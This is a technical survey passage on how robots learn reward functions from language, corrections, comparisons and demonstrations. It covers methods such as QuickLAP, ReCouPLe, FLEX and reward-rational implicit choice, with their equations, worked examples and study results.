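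ActiveLanguage therefore uses a linear reward to choose its questions and a neural network to learn from the answers. This worked well with simulated people whose rewards were linear in the underlying features. If an owner prefers one speed to anything faster or slower, the linear model could give poor estimates of which motions would be informative, even if the network could in principle learn the preference.

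### Active queries with people

In a third study, ten new participants each gave 20 phrases about random motions and 20 about motions that the robot had chosen. Half of them started with the random motions. The project's website, *Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, reports that the average survey score was 8.31% higher for the chosen motions. Participants also rated the resulting behaviour somewhat higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

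Hirota and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small set of motions. The robot had only 32 to choose from, so 20 random queries would cover about 15 of them on average if repeats were allowed, and 20 if not. Random and active queries therefore overlapped heavily. The simulations ran for 50 queries and drew on hundreds of motions, so choosing queries well could matter much more. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a study with more motions and more people.

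The small set also made the learning task easier in both user studies. To satisfy a participant, the reward model only had to rank one good motion above 31 others. A robot that plans new motions would search for the highest-scoring one, which might be unlike any its owner has commented on. Errors in the reward model that were harmless among 32 recorded motions could then lead to bad behaviour.

Choosing queries only for information has other drawbacks. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) notes that reducing uncertainty about the weights may be the wrong objective if the robot's goal is something else. If two sets of weights lead to the same motion, the owner gains nothing from helping the robot distinguish them. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that users may see no progress when a robot asks only informative questions, because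 it keeps showing motions it is unsure about instead of good ones. The third study partly avoided this problem by showing participants the robot's best motion after every five phrases, and a household robot could do the same.

Active querying also can't make up for gaps in what the embeddings cover, such as objects missing from the training data. Most training phrases describe a change in only one feature. If the owner says "slower near the stove, but otherwise faster", the robot has to represent two opposite wishes as a single direction. Hirota and colleagues suggest using a language model to split such remarks into simpler ones and to interpret vague requests like "be careful around that stove" in context.

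## Using language to identify which aspect of behaviour matters

When a person says "be careful" while pushing a robot's arm, the remark and the push are each easier to interpret than they would be alone. Several recent methods therefore combine words with other kinds of feedback, using the words to work out which aspect of the robot's behaviour the person cares about.

### One push, two explanations

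Suppose a robot is carrying a mug past a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, accidentally raising the mug as well. On comparable scales, the push increases the mug's distance from the laptop by 0.2 and its height by 0.3. The robot can't tell whether its owner cares about the distance, the height or both.

If the robot learns from the push alone, it raises both weights and will carry the mug too high even when no laptop is nearby. Updating only the feature that changed most, as Losey and colleagues propose, would be worse, because the robot would learn only about height. If the owner also says "keep away from the laptop", the robot has good reason to leave the weight on height unchanged.

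### Combining the words with the push

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use a language model to interpret what people say while they correct a robot. The robot already has a list of features and a weight for each. After every correction, GPT-4o receives the person's words, a description of each feature and the amount by which the push changed it. It then responds to two prompts:

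- The first asks which features the words are about. GPT-4o marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).
- The second asks how much the weight on each feature should change ($\mu_i$), and how confident GPT-4o is in that answer ($m_i$, from 0 to 1).

The robot treats $\mu_i$ as a noisy measurement of the difference between the person's weight and its own. The lower the confidence, the higher the variance $s_i$ that it assigns to this measurement:

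$$s_i = k^2\left(\frac{1-m_i}{m_i+0.001}\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is a constant. The relevance marks determine a second variance, $v_i$, which controls how freely each weight can change. It is about 1 for a relevant feature and one millionth for an irrelevant one. If $\delta_i$ is the change that the push made in feature $i$, the most probable new weight is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{s_i}{s_i+v_i}\,v_i\delta_i + \frac{v_i}{s_i+v_i}\,\mu_i.$$

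Here $v_i\delta_i$ is the update that a robot would make from the push alone, with step size $v_i$. The robot therefore takes a weighted average of what the push implies and what the words imply, with more weight on the words when GPT-4o is confident.

In the example, suppose both weights start at zero and $k$ is 1. For "keep away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks only the distance as relevant and suggests raising its weight by 0.8, with a confidence of 0.8. For "careful!", it marks both features as relevant and suggests raising each weight by 0.4, with a confidence of 0.2.

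| | Distance from the laptop | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Change made by the push | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| New weight, push alone | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| New weight, push and "careful!" | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| New weight, push and "keep away from the laptop" | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The vague remark changes almost nothing, while the specific one resolves the ambiguity. To prevent sudden jumps, the robot also limits $\mu_i$ to five times the change that the push made in feature $i$, so words can't affect the weight on a feature that the push left unchanged.

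### Tests in simulation

Abi Nader and colleagues tested QuickLAP on a simulated car and robot arm. A simulated person corrected each motion according to a set of true weights and said one of six phrases, which in the car tests ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table shows the average squared difference between the learned and true weights, after scaling both to a common size. "Relevance only" uses GPT-4o's relevance marks but not its suggested changes.

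| Scene | Push only | Relevance only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, a cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Two lanes, a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |

Abi Nader and colleagues report a reduction in error of over 70%, but this holds only for the first two driving scenes. The reduction was 23% and 35% in the other two and 56% for the arm. Even "Be careful" reduced the average error in the driving scenes, from 0.514 without words to 0.277, while "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.167.

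Knowing which features were relevant made almost no difference for the arm and only a small difference in the busier driving scenes. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4o's suggestions about how far to change the weights. These suggestions may have reflected common-sense priorities, such as treating hitting a cone as worse than driving through a puddle. The true weights had the same priorities, so a person with unusual ones might benefit less.

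A "language only" version updated the weights using only GPT-4o's suggestions and did about as well as the full method, with errors of 0.202 in the four-lane scene and 0.043 for the arm. The name is misleading, because GPT-4o still received information about how the push had changed each feature. Without this information, GPT-4o could no longer identify what vague remarks referred to, and the error rose considerably.

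### Fifteen drivers

The push mattered more with real people. Fifteen non-experts taught the simulated car using a steering wheel, pedals and a microphone. Each watched the behaviour they were to teach, corrected the car, then watched what it had learned. They did this with QuickLAP, the push-only method and the language-only version, with a different scene for each method.

QuickLAP learned significantly more accurately than the push-only method (p = 0.040) and the language-only version (p = 0.015), and participants preferred it to both. They also rated it as significantly more understandable and collaborative than the push-only method. Its average ratings for ease of use and predictability were higher too, but not significantly. Abi Nader and colleagues think these last two differences weren't significant because participants gave feedback in the same way with every method. If so, the study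 can't show whether people would find it worthwhile to explain their corrections.

The language-only version probably did worse because people often described a manoeuvre instead of a feature. A driver who says "Move to the right lane" could be worried about a cone, a puddle or another car. In a pilot study where 12 expert users corrected the robot arm, the two versions had similar errors.

Interpreting each correction took about 3 to 6 seconds, including recording and transcribing the speech. That may be acceptable for a slow robot arm, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 40 metres in 3 seconds. The researchers expect that smaller models running on the device could cut the delay to less than a second.

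### Giving a reason for a choice

Choices between motions can be as ambiguous as pushes. Suppose a person always prefers the motion in which the robot picks up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube always happens to be red. A reward model that favours red predicts all these choices correctly but fails when the larger cube is blue. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) address this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* by attaching a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger".

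Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a motion by an embedding $\phi$ and the description of the task by an embedding $\theta$, and the reward is $\phi\cdot\theta$. The language model T5, whose parameters stay fixed, turns the reason into an embedding $\psi$. ReCouPLe then splits the motion's embedding into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

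Both $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ and $\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$ contribute to the reward. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$, the part tied to the stated reason, so that part has to account for the choice. A strict version of the method also penalises any difference in $\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$ between the two motions. A looser version only encourages $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ to differ more than $\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$ does. Another term keeps $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ from making up the whole reward.

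For example, let $\psi$ = (1, 0) and $\theta$ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the person prefers a motion with embedding (0.5, 0.9) to one with (0.4, 0.1). The rewards are 1.02 and 0.32, so the model already predicts the choice. But only 0.06 of the 0.70 difference comes from the reason's part, and the rest could be due to colour. The loss on the reason's part is 0.66, close to the 0.69 of a random guess, and the strict version adds a penalty based on the remaining difference of 0.64. To reduce both the loss and the penalty, the network has to represent the motions so that size explains the choice.

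The researchers trained reward models on tasks in which the larger cube was always red and tasks in which it was always blue, then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the models still preferred the correct motion, averaged over the tasks. The models without reasons were trained on the same tasks together.

| Input | Training tasks | Without reasons | With reasons (strict version) |
|---|---|---|---|
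| Size, colour and position of each cube | 2 | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Size, colour and position of each cube | 4 | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Camera images | 2 | 42.0% | 84.7% |
| Camera images | 4 | 70.5% | 98.5% |

Reasons helped most with images, where models without reasons often relied on colour. When the models received the cubes' properties directly and trained on four tasks, reasons made little difference, and the model with reasons did slightly worse on one task.

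People may not need to explain every choice. With two tasks and direct access to the cubes' properties, accuracy on the picking task was 60% when no choices had reasons, 78% when a quarter did, and 82% when all did. Reasons also raised accuracy from 55% to 66% on a task that the models hadn't trained on.

However, none of these reasons came from a person. In the cube tests, the reason was always the true cause of the choice, and even the task description mentioned "the larger cube". The results show how much a model can gain from correct reasons, but not how often people would give correct ones.

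### One choice per aspect

People may also find it hard to say which of two motions is better overall. For example, a robot that serves toast with a spatula but drops it is more hygienic than one that delivers it safely with its gripper, but less careful. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets annotators name aspects like these in their own words and choose the better motion on each.

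The researchers fit a single reward model to all these choices, using a vision-language model that receives images of the motion and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, applied separately to each aspect. Because the question names the aspect in words, the model can treat "speed" and "fast" as similar.

A robot policy based on π0.5 then trains on all the recorded motions, good and bad, with each motion's scores written in the prompt. When the robot is in use, the prompt contains the scores the user wants, such as "Speed: 2" for a speed score two standard deviations above average. Because the method doesn't need to combine the aspects into one reward, a user can change the robot's priorities without retraining it.

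The table shows success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task for each method. One method learns from overall choices and another from choices by aspect. The third imitates the original demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts.

| Task | Imitation | Overall choices | Choices by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 30% | 10% | 70% |
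| Fold shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The cube task exaggerates the advantage, because it tests whether a user can redirect the robot by asking for different scores, which the other methods don't allow. Without that task, choices by aspect still outperform imitation by 33 percentage points. The number of choices doesn't explain the lead over overall choices, since Torne and colleagues collected about the same number for both methods on most tasks. Each choice also took little more than half as long when people judged several aspects of the same pair of videos.

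The results provide less evidence about letting people name the aspects. Annotators named them in the toast task, using 41 different names that fell into six topics. For the table and the cube, the researchers had fixed the aspects in advance.

Keeping the aspects separate can be useful even without language. In simulations, each aspect had a fixed output instead of being identified by name. In one task, the demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. A policy trained on separate scores for speed and peg learned to place the nut quickly on the right peg, taking 253 time steps on average, compared with 392 for a policy trained on overall choices.

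### When the robot lacks the feature

QuickLAP can change the weights on a robot's features, but it can't help if the robot has no feature for laptops. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX that uses language to edit the list of features itself. Suppose the owner of a robot carrying coffee says, "Don't spill on my laptop!" GPT-4o then takes three steps:

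1. **Add.** It checks whether the existing features cover the remark. If not, it names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
2. **Generalize.** It infers the purpose of the remark and broadens features to match. If the purpose is to protect electronics, distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronic devices.
3. **Mask.** It goes through the features one by one and removes any that don't matter for the task, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

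Demonstrations then determine the weights. It makes sense to use language first to identify what matters, because a demonstration shows how far to stay from a laptop but not whether the laptop was the reason for the detour.

The researchers tested FLEX in a simple grid world where the correct response to a remark required one, two or all three of these edits. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in all seven cases, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible behaviour and 1 is the best. The lowest score was 0.59 for a method that could only add features, and 0.43 for one that started with a long list and could only remove them. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99, so the separate steps made FLEX more reliable.

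Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm over a series of five scenes. They rated FLEX significantly better at performing the task, understanding what they wanted and avoiding unintended changes than the method that only added features. FLEX's advantage over the method that only removed features was significant only for understanding. FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but these differences weren't significant. As in the QuickLAP study, the researchers told participants which preference to teach.

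### When the language model misreads the person

The four methods ask different things of the language model, so its errors have different effects.

| Method | What the language model has to get right | Likely effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLAP | The relevant features, the change in their weights and its own confidence | A confident mistake overrides the push |
| Reasons for choices | An embedding that captures the reason | The reward model credits the wrong quality |
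| Choices by aspect | The quality that a name refers to | Scores for that aspect are wrong until further choices correct them |
| FLEX | The features the person has in mind, and how general they are | Demonstrations set weights on the wrong features |

QuickLAP's update assumes that GPT-4o's suggestions are right on average and that its confidence is realistic. Some participants' mistakes caused no trouble. One said "coin" instead of "cone", but GPT-4o could work out what they meant because the scene contained a cone. Another accidentally steered towards an obstacle while saying "stay away", and the car avoided learning the wrong lesson because it also used the words. But if GPT-4o reports a confidence of 1, $s_i$ is zero and the robot makes the whole suggested change, even to a feature GPT-4o has marked as irrelevant. The cap on $\mu_i$ is then the only limit on the error.

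Misreading a person's instructions can lead to worse behaviour than not using them at all. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025), a related method, uses language models to infer a person's weights from instructions and explanations, and combines the result with choices between motions. In a household task with simulated feedback, a method that used only choices produced behaviour that cost 1.40 more than the best possible after five pieces of feedback. With four of the five language models tested, MAPLE reduced the extra cost to between 0.55 and 1.00. With GPT-4o-mini it rose to 3.90, because the model inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions. Yet the weights learned with GPT-4o-mini predicted the person's choices correctly 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the method without language, so a test of accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem.

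A wrong reason could do similar harm in ReCouPLe. If a person prefers a motion because it is gentle but says it was faster, training attributes the preference to speed, and the strict version discourages the model from using gentleness to explain the preference. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable, but they didn't test false ones. Choices by aspect depend less on interpretation, because the person makes each judgement and the model learns from many examples what "hygiene" looks like. Annotators could still mean different things by a word like "quality".

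When the researchers tested each step separately in the grid world over 105 trials, FLEX made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding features, 5.7% when generalizing and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. An unnecessary feature may do little harm because demonstrations can give it a weight near zero, but they can't give a weight to a missing feature.

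Errors are more likely when a person's wishes are unusual, because FLEX relies on GPT-4o's common sense. If someone wants the robot to avoid only one particular laptop, it may also avoid their phone. FLEX also ignores what words imply about how strong a preference is. If the person says "stay even further away from the laptop" and the robot already has the right feature, only new demonstrations can increase the distance.

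The owner may not notice for some time that the robot's list of features is wrong. In one test sequence, a phone lies next to the laptop, and a robot whose list includes laptops but not phones avoids both. The error shows only when someone takes the laptop away and the robot carries coffee over the phone. Because FLEX's features have readable names, a robot could show its owner the list and ask whether anything is missing, but participants in the study saw only the robot's motions.

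## Comparing corrections, choices and demonstrations

A robot's owner could push its arm, tell it to stay farther from a laptop, choose between two motions or demonstrate a third. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single model for all these kinds of feedback, which makes it easier to compare what a system can learn from each.

### Every response as a choice

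The model treats any response as a choice, even if the person doesn't think of it that way. To apply it, a developer has to specify which options the person had and what behaviour each option corresponds to. Both are obvious when someone picks one of two motions, but less so when someone turns a robot off. In that case, the person could either turn the robot off, which corresponds to a motion that stops at that moment, or leave it running, which corresponds to the motion the robot had planned. Turning it off therefore implies that stopping was better than the plan.

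If option $c$ leads to behaviour $y_c$, the probability that the person picks it is

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta R^*(x,y_c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R^*(x,y_{c'})}},$$

where the sum covers all the options. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good options (it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO). At zero, the person picks at random, and as it grows, they almost always pick the best. With two options and $\beta$ = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

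Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only how far people fall short of the best option on average, this formula adds the fewest assumptions. In the email example, the draft, the sent version and the best possible email had rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta$ = 1, a manager choosing among them would pick them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, and fall short of the best reward by 0.42 on average.

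Even so, the best email is always the most likely choice. A manager who regularly stops halfway doesn't fit this model, so the assistant would wrongly conclude that the half-edited email is the best of the three. If it assumes that the manager chose only between the draft and the sent version, it learns less but avoids this mistake. Jeon and colleagues classify coactive feedback this way, as a comparison between the original and the improved version. The table applies their approach to the main kinds of feedback in earlier sections.

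| Feedback | Options | Implied preference | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on a lower result | The ranking shown, and the same ranking with that result moved up | The new ranking is better | The user clicked because of relevance, not position |
| Edit | The draft and the edited version | The edited version is better | The system could have known the reason for the change |
| Push | Every push the person could have made | The resulting motion is better than those from other pushes | The robot has correctly worked out the motion the person wanted |
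| Comparative phrase | Every phrase the person considered | This change would help more than the others | The person knew the other phrases were available |
| Choice between two outputs | The two outputs | The chosen one is better | The person noticed the differences that matter |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The demonstration is at least as good as all of it | The person is skilled enough to show the best behaviour |

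A robot can learn more from a correction if it assumes the person chose from a larger set of options, but there is also more room for error if the developer has specified those options wrongly. Suppose an owner pushes the robot's arm down by 20 cm. If the robot treats the push as an improvement, it learns only that the lower path is better than the original. If it treats the push as a choice among all possible pushes, it also infers that 20 cm was better than 10 or 40. That inference is unjustified if the owner couldn't reach any lower.

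An improved motion can be read as a demonstration or as a comparison with the original, and a single update of the preference perceptron is compatible with both readings. Jeon and colleagues describe the update in Jain and colleagues' robots as one step towards treating the improved motion as a demonstration, but treating it as a comparison would move the weights in the same direction. The readings diverge when a system keeps training on the same motion. A system that treats the motion as a comparison has little left to learn once the improved motion scores well above the original, whereas one that treats it as a demonstration keeps training until the improved motion scores higher than every alternative, including motions that the user would have liked more.

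The shared formula also lets a system combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the responses, provided each response depends only on the reward. In one example, Jeon and colleagues started with 1,371 possible sets of weights for a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They ruled out some with a hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes, and more with one improved motion and one comparison. All the remaining weights led to the right motion in those scenes and in two new ones. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the idea, so it doesn't show how often so little feedback would be enough.

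### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, using ten simulated environments: six in which a body such as an ant or a swimmer learns to move, three driving tasks and one robot-arm task. For each kind of feedback, they generated 10,000 examples per environment, trained a reward model on them, and trained an agent with that model. Most of the feedback was about clips of up to 50 time steps.

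| Feedback | How the researchers simulated it | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 based on the clip's true reward | To predict the score |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher true reward wins, with near ties left out | To prefer the winner |
| Correction | An expert agent starts where the clip started and does better | To prefer the expert's clip to the original |
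| Demonstration | The same expert clips | To prefer them to random behaviour |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar moments | To predict that average |
| Comparison of descriptions | The group with the higher average wins | To prefer the winner |

Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best for the swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. For the swimmer and the ant, agents trained on feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice for language models, had no general advantage over other kinds of feedback.

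Descriptions succeeded partly because the feedback was simulated. The simulated descriptions gave the average true reward of individual moments, whereas a rating or comparison covered a whole clip. People would struggle to describe 10,000 groups of moments this precisely, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect.

Reward models trained on corrections and demonstrations correlated less with the true reward than those trained on other kinds of feedback. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the experts, because these two kinds of feedback came from the experts' behaviour and not directly from the true reward. But correlation was a poor guide to how well an agent would perform. Agents in the humanoid environment came close to the experts despite low correlations, while those in the ant environment did poorly even though the correlation was high.

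The researchers then added random errors with a standard deviation of up to three times the range of the rewards, then cut off extreme values. Descriptions tolerated errors best, while ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. These tests are only a rough guide to how people's mistakes would affect each method. In comparisons, the errors mostly reversed close calls, whereas a person might also press the wrong button. For demonstrations, the researchers altered the recorded positions and actions afterwards rather than recording a clumsy demonstrator.

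Combining all six types of feedback had mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models, and in one version gave more weight to models with more certain predictions. The combination matched the best single type of feedback in an environment with a running cheetah, but did no better than the average of the single types in one with a two-legged walker. In an earlier trial with the cheetah, every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the least effective type in that trial, and averaging a good reward model with a poor one can make the predictions worse. Fitting one reward model to all the feedback, as Jeon and colleagues propose, might avoid this, but Metz and colleagues didn't test it.

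### What unlimited feedback could reveal

Another way to compare kinds of feedback is by what a system could learn from an unlimited amount of each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who knows the true reward, makes no mistakes and selects the feedback. It assumes a linear reward, measures ambiguity by how many sets of weights remain consistent with the feedback, and proves that comparisons can leave less ambiguity than corrections.

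Comparisons have this advantage because they can rank motions that start from different states, whereas a corrected motion starts from the same state as the original. Any inequality that a correction provides could also come from a comparison. The advantage therefore requires at least two starting states, and at least one ranking of motions across those states that corrections don't already imply.

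Suppose a robot sometimes fetches a mug from the sink and sometimes from the shelf. It can take two routes from each:

| Route | Start | Avoids the laptop | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sink | 1 | 0 |
| B | Sink | 0 | 0 |
| C | Shelf | 0 | 1 |
| D | Shelf | 0 | 0 |

The owner's weights are 2 for avoiding the laptop and 1 for speed. The owner can correct B to A, and D to C. These corrections show that neither weight is negative, which leaves a quarter of the weight vector's possible directions. Repeating them won't teach the robot which feature matters more. Comparing A and C would, because the owner prefers A, which means avoiding the laptop matters more than speed. That leaves an eighth of the directions.

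The missing information makes no difference at the sink or the shelf, because A and C are the best routes whenever both weights are positive. It matters if the robot later starts from a doorway, where the fast route passes the laptop and the slow one avoids it. But a correction there would supply the missing information, since both routes start in the same place. Larian and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if motions in one environment never differ in some respect, even unlimited feedback there can't show how much that respect matters elsewhere.

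Comparisons between different starting states are also unusual in practice, since people in ordinary RLHF compare two answers to the same prompt. If both options in a comparison must share a starting state, unlimited comparisons provide the same inequalities as unlimited corrections, and comparisons lose their advantage. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that choosing between two drafts of an email would reveal more than editing one.

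Demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback when feedback was limited. Larian and colleagues simulated between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback in a grid world with two features. Demonstrations always left the least ambiguity, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Comparisons came close only after about 15 pieces of feedback. A perfect demonstration rules out every alternative from the same start, while a comparison rules out only one. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when a simulated system could choose what feedback to ask for. Demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later.

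Less ambiguity about the reward doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Larian and colleagues also developed an algorithm that first selects informative environments, then informative feedback within them. When it made the selections, all four kinds of feedback led to zero regret in new grid worlds. With random selections in a lava-avoidance task, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The stops tended to occur just before the agent entered the lava, while two randomly chosen motions rarely differed in whether they touched it.

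### Why improvements can still lead to faster learning

These results may seem to contradict the claim of Tucker and colleagues that coactive learning is faster than learning from choices between two outputs. They argue that its regret falls as quickly as that of methods which receive the best output every time. But the two claims concern different problems:

| | Larian and colleagues' theorem | Regret bound for coactive learning |
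|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How many reward functions still fit the feedback | The average reward lost through the system's proposals |
| Amount of feedback | Unlimited | $T$ rounds |
| Who finds the better option | A teacher who knows the true reward | The user, starting from the system's proposal |
| Mistakes | None | Allowed, but they raise the bound |

A system can have low regret without identifying the reward. The news app in the earlier example learned to show the reader's favourite article without learning how the other two compared. A coactive system stops learning once its proposals are good enough that the user stops correcting them, so it would never collect all the corrections in the theorem.

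A system can also identify the reward and still have high regret. For example, an assistant could learn a manager's taste accurately by showing the manager two random drafts of every email for a year. Its regret would still be high because the manager would have spent that year reading random drafts instead of good ones.

The theorem also does not assume that the system picks both options, which Shivaswamy and Joachims identify as the key feature of dueling feedback. Larian and colleagues' teacher knows the true reward and can pick the most revealing pair. In coactive learning, the user does part of this selection by supplying an improved option, though in CoRLL's experiments an expert model stood in for the user.

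### The cost to the person

None of these comparisons between types of feedback measures how much work each type takes. Metz and colleagues used 10,000 examples of each, and Larian and colleagues counted a demonstration and a comparison each as one piece of feedback. If a demonstration takes ten times as long as a comparison, their ranking for small amounts of feedback could change. Assumptions about effort can also be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' study, people took less time to type phrases than to make comparisons. Jeon and colleagues point out that a system could consider how much of a person's time each type takes when deciding what to ask for, but their experiments didn't do this.

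Effort also affects what a system can infer when people choose how to give feedback. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this choice is evidence about the reward. In their example, a person can either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. If every possible correction would take the robot through lava, switching it off suggests that lava is very bad. If the person corrects the path instead, reaching the goal must be worth the trouble. In simulation, robots learned more when they also considered the kind of feedback the person had not chosen. But when the simulated person chose between the two at random, robots that assumed the person had a good reason had high regret.

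Real people may give whichever response is easiest. A manager might delete a draft because no edit could fix it, or because writing a two-line email from scratch is quicker than editing the draft. Jeon and colleagues note that their model could account for effort, but a developer would then need to know how much effort each response takes, which varies with the person and the task.
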